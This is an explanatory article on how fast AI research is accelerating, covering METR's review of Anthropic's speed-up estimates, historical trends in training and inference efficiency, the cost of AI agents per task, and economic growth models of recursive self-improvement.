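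Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a lower figure of 4 times. Taken literally, that figure would make AI as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

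Both numbers could be roughly right, by the same calculation as for the kernel. If AI makes 40% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes about 1.6 times faster. The remaining 60% would include waiting for experiments to finish.

### Scores and costs in METR's estimate

METR's main figure describes scores, not the cost of reaching a fixed score. An index of this kind combines many benchmarks by a method called item response theory, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. In a common form of it, the chance that a model succeeds on a task is

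1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the difficulty of the task and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The method finds the values that best fit the results, so it can put models on one scale even if they took different tests. Nothing in the formula depends on what a model spent to get its score.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is indirect evidence about software efficiency. Suppose that the index rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows tenfold, and that physical compute used to grow fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 12-fold. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow 112-fold a year. If physical compute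 still grows fourfold, software efficiency would have to grow 28-fold a year, which is three times as fast as before when measured in doublings.

The growth rates in this example are invented, and the conversion only works if other spending stays the same. Even when training compute does not explain a higher score, the model may have used more inference compute on each question. Epoch AI found signs of this problem when it studied the faster progress that began around the arrival of reasoning models. Most of its measures showed an acceleration, but one based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Epoch suggests that companies may not have trained their models for such tight limits, so the result raises the possibility that the other gains came from spending but does not prove it.

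Model size raises a similar difficulty. Mythos replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest model series. The blogger dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump in scores at Mythos, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. The jump would be a one-off gain that came partly from using a larger model. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump with a smaller change in slope would lower the estimate of how fast progress continues.

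### Other explanations for the acceleration

A pseudonymous writer on AI offers a different account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and trained them by large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models began to improve faster by a similar factor in late 2025. The cause may therefore have been that Anthropic made the same change in training later than OpenAI, rather than that it had help from AI research assistants.

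On this account, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the acceleration, the line should get steeper as the assistants improve. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025, and thinks AI's contribution has grown since. The disagreement is therefore mostly about 2026, and especially about three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Three models are too few to distinguish a straight line from a curve with any confidence.

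METR also considered evidence beyond these scores, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure is therefore an expert judgement that the public largely can't check.

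Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further cautions from METR. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. However, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

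### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public statements have given somewhat lower figures. Its public risk report in August 2026 said that AI had sped up research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

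The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

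METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier studies had shown that people are poor at judging how AI affects their own work.

Anthropic's later estimates rose. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes the unreleased models. These later figures come from benchmark scores, while the risk report's factor of 2 refers to the speed of research, so comparing them does not show how much the speed-up grew between August and October.

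Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is hard to pin down. He defends the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". To show how much of the progress is an efficiency gain, Anthropic would need to publish how much training compute its newer models need to match an older one, and how much inference compute each model uses to get its score.

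## Historical records of compute, price and cost per task

Anthropic has not published those figures, but outside researchers have estimated similar ones for the whole AI industry. They use public records of scores, training compute and prices to calculate how fast the resources needed for a fixed result have fallen. People did most of the work behind these trends, so the records are a baseline for judging what agents add.

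### Training compute for a fixed result

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to a formula for the loss:

loss = *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*.

*N* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then represent better algorithms as a yearly increase in the effective size of both *N* and *D*. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so if new algorithms reach the same loss with a quarter of the parameters and half the data, they need about an eighth of the compute.

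The best fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The 700-fold fall since GPT-2 works out to a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is close to that estimate.

The formula wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good software in any given year. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review for Epoch AI. The true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

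Loss also says little about what a recent model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They related capability to training compute *F* by

capability = *k* × ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* is how much capability rises with compute and *b* is the quality of the software. To find *k*, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the slope within each family gives *k*. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

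e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

Because *k* is in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect on the estimated fall. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a fall by a factor of about 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of about 20. The full range of factors is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Some of the sixfold fall may also reflect a shift from training compute to inference compute. The formula includes only training compute, so whatever reasoning models gain by using more inference compute counts as better software. One estimate is that switching to reasoning models helps about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute, but substantially raises inference costs.

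### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI. The post estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an already achieved score falls. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 60 a year, while the median slope implies a factor of 16. The post forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

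These lines pass through very few models. The Epoch AI review notes that this kind of calculation gives a 30,000-fold fall in compute per year at one score. It also compares GPT-5 with Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier, performed similarly and used around five times as much training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a 244-million-fold fall in a year. A simpler explanation is that Grok 4's developers used more compute than they needed to.

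Matching an existing model's performance is also easier than reaching it first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers. This method, called distillation, produced DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Such records leave out the compute used to train the larger model. If the larger model takes 100 units and the smaller one takes 3, the record shows a 33-fold saving, even though the smaller model could not have been made without the 100 units used first.

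An agent at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so a catch-up rate overstates how quickly it could reduce the training compute for a new ability. The rate is more relevant once a company has trained one capable AI researcher, because distillation might then let it run many more copies on the same hardware.

The review's own best guess, which covers all stages of training, is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

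### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates treat better software as one multiplier that applies equally to small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing well-known inventions from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most inventions made less than a twofold difference. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over a typical model from before 2017, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains, because the inventions partly do the same job.

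According to other studies, three advances that the experiments left out might contribute further factors of 2, 3 and 1.6, which would bring the total to about 76. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 over roughly the same period, about 290 times as large.

*On the Origin* attributes most of the gap to the Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. When the researchers trained both at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

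This happens when loss falls faster with compute for one architecture than for the other. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is proportional to *C*^(−*p*) for the old architecture and *C*^(−*q*) for the new one, where *C* is training compute. To match a new model trained with *C*, the old architecture needs more compute by a factor proportional to

*C*^(*q*/*p* − 1).

If *q* equals *p*, the advantage is the same at every size. If *q* is 25% larger than *p*, the advantage grows tenfold each time *C* grows 10,000-fold, even if nobody invents anything else.

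A second change, in how developers divided compute between model size and training data, had a similar effect. Until 2022, many developers followed advice to spend most of any extra compute on making the model larger. Research on a model called Chinchilla then showed that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The old advice wasted little compute in small training runs, but the waste increased as runs grew.

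On the trend among notable AI models, a training run in 2023 used about 10²² calculations. Extended to runs of that size, the measurements give these gains since 2012:

| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| The other changes counted | 2.6 times | No |
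| All together | 3,360 times | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 1,309 out of the total 3,360, or 88% of the gain measured in doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data might explain some of that gap, as might many small inventions that nobody has tested.

The table extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations each to runs of about 10²², so a slight error in the slope would change the totals a lot. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still make up most of the gain when the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller. They also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM, which few people have tried to scale up, could narrow its disadvantage.

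### If compute stops growing

A developer with a fixed amount of compute could have gained more than the factor of 2.6. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers immediately gives the full benefit of the switch for runs of that size, though the benefit can't grow later if the compute budget stays fixed.

*On the Origin* suggests that all the algorithmic progress in its period may have produced only about a 20-fold gain for runs of 10¹⁶ calculations, or 1.3-fold a year. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved more. Developers whose budgets grew along with the industry's saw a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. Much of what earlier studies measured as a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have been two ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

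The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. Recent Transformers use a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text activates only some of the parameters. This reduces the compute needed by a constant factor of about 2. If a company keeps building such models with more compute every year, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise relative to an ordinary Transformer. A company that already uses Transformers can't repeat the gain from switching to them, so the historical rate is a poor guide to what it can expect on a fixed budget.

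Estimates based on the capability scale are more optimistic. The leading models gain about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues (2025) calculate that better software would still add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute stayed constant. But their calculation assumes that software gains don't depend on compute scale, which is disputed.

Recent experience suggests that progress would not halt completely if training compute stopped growing. The Epoch AI review reports that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and gives better data as the more likely reason. Companies now filter their data, write synthetic examples and build practice environments for the tasks they care about. This work may not depend on ever larger training runs, but OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, which records of training compute do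 not include.

Scale also affects which improvements an agent can find. The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun tested ideas on a very small model, where an idea that would greatly improve a large run may show little benefit. In an article for Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team similarly concluded from past research that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. An agent with little compute for experiments would therefore tend to find small changes like those that make up the 2.6.

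### The price of a fixed score

The inference compute behind commercial models is mostly secret, so researchers use prices to estimate it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for those tokens. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

ln(price) = *c* + *d* × ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) + *g* × *t*,

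where *y* is the score, *t* is the date in years, and *c*, *d* and *g* are constants. Since the formula holds the score fixed, *g* gives the rate at which the price of that score changes.

The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year. These estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

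To reduce the effect of profit margins on these prices, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many providers compete to offer these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. Among open-weight models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Limiting the analysis to these models lowered the mathematics figure much more, from 11.7 to 4.7, which suggests that competition explains much of the fall in price there.

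To remove hardware gains, they assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year and divided 4.6 by 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. That leaves a 3.22-fold fall per year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The hardware data they cite are titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". A 30% gain in performance per dollar means dividing by 1.3 instead, which would give about 3.5, a small difference compared with the width of the interval.

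The estimate depends much more on leaving out models that didn't improve on earlier ones. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the yearly rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond, with hardware gains removed, fell from a factor of 3.22 to 0.85. A given score still became about 1.2 times cheaper each year, but that is less than the assumed fall in hardware costs, so the estimate shows no gain from software. The interval of 0.43 to 1.70 is also consistent with a modest gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers design many models for other purposes, such as speed or a skill the benchmark doesn't test. The 3.22 figure is appropriate for a laboratory that always picks the most economical model available, but it describes the best models rather than the average one.

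Prices also fell at different rates for different tasks, and much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the best group of models and 1.7 for the weakest. When a level of performance is new, it is expensive and developers have had little time to reduce its cost.

Progress appears slower in an independent measurement of energy use. With hardware gains removed, efficiency rose by a factor of 3.1 between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8 per year.

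| Estimate | What fell | Times per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss | 2.7 | 1.8–5.3 |
| *On the Origin* | Training compute, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a fixed capability | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI review | All training compute, best guess | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Training compute to catch up, forecast | 20 | 2–200 |
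| *The Price of Progress* | Inference cost of a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |

The last row is the closest to what Tadepalli's growth model needs, because the others describe training.

### Price per token and price per task

News reports usually give the price of a token. According to Fortune (June 2026), that price has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which something gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that their total spending rises.

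The price of a token says nothing about how many tokens a task needs. For a buyer who can recognise a correct result,

cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose the price of tokens falls by 90%, but a new reasoning model uses twenty times as many per attempt and solves 60% of tasks instead of 40%. Despite the lower price, each attempt costs twice as much and each solved task costs a third more. The new model might still be good value if it solves tasks that the old one never could.

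Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary widely. An earlier study by Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that token prices at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. *The Price of Progress* finds a factor of 5 to 10, partly because it counts the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It also covers a later period and many more models.

The average price customers pay is even harder to interpret, because they switch between models. Fortune (September 2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from $1.15 in March. The share of their use going to the most advanced models also fell, from 53% to 45% over a few weeks in August and September. If those models cost $1.50 per million tokens and all others cost 20 cents, that shift alone would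 lower the average price by 12% without any model becoming cheaper or more efficient.

The choice of model can affect cost per task far more than a year of falling prices. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measured the cost of agents that answer questions about company data, at list prices from 6 October 2026. Agents cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, so Astra cost more than 150 times as much. To justify the extra $8.40, Astra would have to raise the success rate by more than eight percentage points if a correct answer is worth $100, and by 84 points if it is worth $10.

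In the same study, splitting the work among several cooperating agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on how the model tended to behave.

### Whether frontier agents improve by spending more

The best available score may get more expensive even though the cost of reaching a fixed score falls every year. On three benchmarks, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, according to *The Price of Progress*. The benchmarks stayed the same, so the increase came from larger models and longer reasoning.

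Toby Ord raised the same concern about agents in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which asks how their hourly cost has changed. METR's time horizon had grown from a few seconds of human work to a few hours, but METR lets an agent keep working until its results stop improving, regardless of cost. Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the limit of its time horizon by the time a skilled person would need for it.

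METR's total spending is unsuitable for this because some runs continue long after the agent has stopped making progress. Ord instead uses a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with spending. On each curve he marks the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the saturation point, where the curve has nearly flattened and 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

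| Agent | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13, where its curve flattens |
| GPT-5 | Not given | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Skilled person | $120 | About the same |

On tasks that take a person 45 minutes, GPT-5 cost $13 per hour of human work, or about $10 per attempt. On two-hour tasks, an attempt cost about $240, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. On the longest tasks in its range, o3 cost $525 per attempt and failed half the time, while a person would have charged about $180.

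Ord also finds that agents with longer horizons tend to have higher hourly costs. He concludes that there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that growing expenditure accounts for part of METR's trend. If so, agents will be able to do a task some time before it makes economic sense to use them for it.

The curves are good evidence that the last stretch of an agent's time horizon is expensive, but weaker evidence that hourly costs rise from one generation to the next, because the chart covers few models and Ord did not plot cost against release date. Grok 4 came out about a year after the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet both had a lowest hourly cost of $0.40.

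The OpenAI prices are also doubtful. METR estimated them from the cost of an older model, and Ord thinks the true figures could be several times lower. If o3 cost a quarter as much, its $350 would fall to about $88, which is less than a person charges. Ord therefore warns against relying on the comparison with human wages.

The cost per task can also rise while the hourly cost stays constant. Suppose agents always cost 5% as much as a person who earns $120 an hour. A one-hour task then costs $6 and an eight-hour task costs $48. Spending per task grows eightfold with the time horizon, but it stays the same share of the human cost. That share would have to rise to show that progress depends on increasing spending.

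#### A test at a fixed price

*The Price of Progress* measures how fast scores rise both overall and at a fixed price. On GPQA Diamond, progress among the most economical models is about half as fast when the price is fixed. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the overall rate, but only to 66% at a fixed price. Higher spending therefore accounts for much of the apparent progress on science questions.

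Holding the price fixed has a much smaller effect elsewhere, slowing progress by about 15% on the mathematics problems and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding more, without directly raising the cost of using a model. SWE-bench tasks are the most similar to METR's, so this result is evidence against the idea that spending drives most of the growth in time horizons. But it is based on only 13 price records, which are too few to settle the question.

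Adjusting for price does not change the estimated rate of progress among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond. However, the newer models in this group were also more expensive, and seven models are too few to reliably separate the effect of price from that of release date.

Ord's concern and the falling price of a fixed score are compatible if one considers the delay between when an agent can first do a task and when it is worth using. Suppose an agent can first do a task at ten times the price that would make it worth using. If the price of that performance then falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the agent becomes economical after 12 to 17 months. The delay stays the same as long as each new ability starts out ten times too expensive. If that starting ratio doubled every year, the delay would grow by four or five months a year.

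For recursive self-improvement, the delay matters most when a company wants to run many agents. The company can pay $525 for one attempt at an important research problem but can't afford millions of attempts.

### What the human record says about agents

Most of the data come from before agents could do much AI research. The data in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues end in 2023, and the prices in *The Price of Progress* end in November 2025. The records therefore show that people found large efficiency gains, but not that an agent could find more, or that the gains would continue without the growing numbers of researchers and chips that accompanied them.

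AlphaEvolve's new kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, an improvement the industry makes in less than four days at its historical rate of 2.7 times a year. To match that rate by itself, an agent would need about a hundred separate 1% savings a year, all for the same training process. The 1.5% speed-up that Opus 4.8 found in the NanoGPT code equals five or six days of progress at the historical rate. The comparison is rough because these agents reduced running time, while the historical rate refers to compute. Still, agents have so far published nothing close to the Transformer in importance.

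A contribution from agents should, in principle, make the resources needed for a fixed result fall faster, but present estimates are too imprecise to show such a change. The central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year. At twice that speed, it would fall by a factor of 36 each year, which is still within the current range of 1 to 50.

Researchers can detect changes in scores sooner, though not reliably. In 2025, Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale on simulated data. They usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but they also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. When they applied the scale to real models, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models and well before agents could do much research.

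## Growth models that use a single measure of AI progress

The historical records cover years in which companies kept adding researchers and chips. Growth models estimate what would happen if AI systems took over the research and the number of chips stayed fixed. Most of these models describe the state of AI with one number, *A*, the efficiency of its software.

### The research equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for innovation in general. In the form that Whitfill and Wu use, it is

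d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^*φ* · *F*^*λ*.

*F* is research input, such as the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* measures how past discoveries affect new ones. When it is below one, each 1% gain takes more research than the last, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. The exponent *λ* is at most one and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

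The two exponents determine the returns to research:

*r* = *λ* / (1 − *φ*).

If *λ* is one, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers. At returns of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. At returns of 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long. At returns of exactly one, each doubling takes twice as much research and the same amount of time, so progress accelerates by itself only when returns are above one.

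If the first doubling takes a year, small differences in returns add up as follows:

| Returns to research | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |

Duplicated work doesn't change the threshold, but it weakens the effect of being above or below it. With *λ* at 0.5 and returns of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 times without duplication.

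Taken literally, returns of 1.2 make software infinitely efficient after about 9.2 years, because the doubling times shrink towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such growth also requires the generation time, the time one pass around the feedback loop takes, to shrink rapidly towards zero. A real loop has a delay, because a company has to train and test a model before the model can do any research. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

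*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds the delay into a model with a similar threshold. The model uses the ratio between how much an improvement adds to research productivity and how much harder it makes further progress. When this ratio is above one, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If the ratio is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however much research the company does. Burtsev measures progress by the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks at a fixed quality, so the model's single number measures only efficiency.

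### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that returns above one are plausible, which would let progress accelerate once AI automates AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.6 times as long. If every value in the range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance of returns above one would be 58%. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

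In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put a lot of probability on returns above one, but their ranges also include values below one. They also warn that the available measures of research input and output are very poor.

Rough estimates of the returns depend heavily on those measures. When software improves at a steady rate, the returns equal the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of these rates. Efficiency has grown between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year, depending on the scale and the stages of training included. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

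| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research input | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2-fold (staff only) | 1.6 |
| 3-fold | 2-fold staff and 3.3-fold chips, weighted equally | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.4 |

Each row uses defensible figures, and together the rows cover more than half of Davidson and Houlden's range on a logarithmic scale. The first two rows differ only in whether chips count as research input. Leaving chips out attributes progress to researchers that may have needed more experiments, and so overstates what extra AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware.

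### Copies counted as researchers

To put AI researchers into the equation, Whitfill and Wu write research labour as

*L* = *H* + *A* · *K* / *c*,

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K* is the compute available for running AI, and *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs when *A* is one. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for 1,000 AI researchers has 2,000 in all. If *A* doubles, it has 3,000.

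This formula uses *A* to calculate how many copies a company can run. That number depends on inference compute, but researchers usually estimate *A* from training compute. If a discovery doubles *A* by halving only the compute needed for training, the formula adds 1,000 researchers even though the company can't run any more copies than before.

The formula also treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of the old ones. Whitfill and Wu apply it only after someone has built an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, which makes the assumption milder, since the company is copying a system that can already do the whole job. For today's models it is much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues make the exchange rate explicit by counting effective AI researchers as

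*K* · *C*^*γ*,

where *C* is capability and *γ* says how much quality is worth in copies. They take *C* from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the capability scale by Ho and colleagues described earlier. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies a *γ* of 0.15 to 0.3 on this scale.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With these values, one copy of Opus 4.8 is worth between 11 and about 120 copies of 3.7 Sonnet. That may be reasonable for routine programming, but not for problems that 3.7 Sonnet fails every time. Tadepalli therefore measures efficiency and the automated task share separately.

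### Adding up the feedback loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., September 2026) treats AI progress as a network of feedback loops. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength.

The simplest version has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second, which the paper calls the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the strengths of the two loops sum to more than one, progress accelerates even without growth in staff or compute. For example, suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.5. If 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and each 1% increase in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, the core loop has a strength of 2 ×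 0.3 = 0.6. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates.

The loops can sum to more than one while people remain essential to research, and having AI do all the research does not guarantee that they will. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design machines therefore also needs an assumption about how fast ideas get harder to find.

A fuller version adds money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys compute and data. The condition then has three channels:

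- the core loop, adjusted for how fast ideas get harder to find;
- revenue that buys training compute and data, which raise capability directly;
- revenue that buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up the search for algorithms.

Acceleration can sustain itself only if the strengths of the three channels sum to more than one. Strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 would be enough, even though no channel could sustain acceleration alone. Such acceleration would not be a software intelligence explosion, because the company would keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues also expect these economic loops to work more slowly.

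Improvements can also spread between laboratories. In an extension of Burtsev's model, a group of laboratories can pass the threshold even if none would alone. If each of two laboratories has an internal loop strength of 0.7 and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the combined strength is 1.1, which is above the threshold.

The main models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* use a single stock of algorithmic efficiency, measured by training compute. Inference compute is an input that a company buys. If an agent does the same research with half the inference compute, the only natural way to represent this in the models is as if the company had bought twice as much.

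### Whether the loops are strong enough

To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at one, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year. They estimate that raising a model's ECI score by one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. With returns of one, getting that 15% from better software takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI useful enough to contribute the equivalent of that effort. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

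Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. After 16 points of progress, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which is too little. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the actual loop was probably even weaker.

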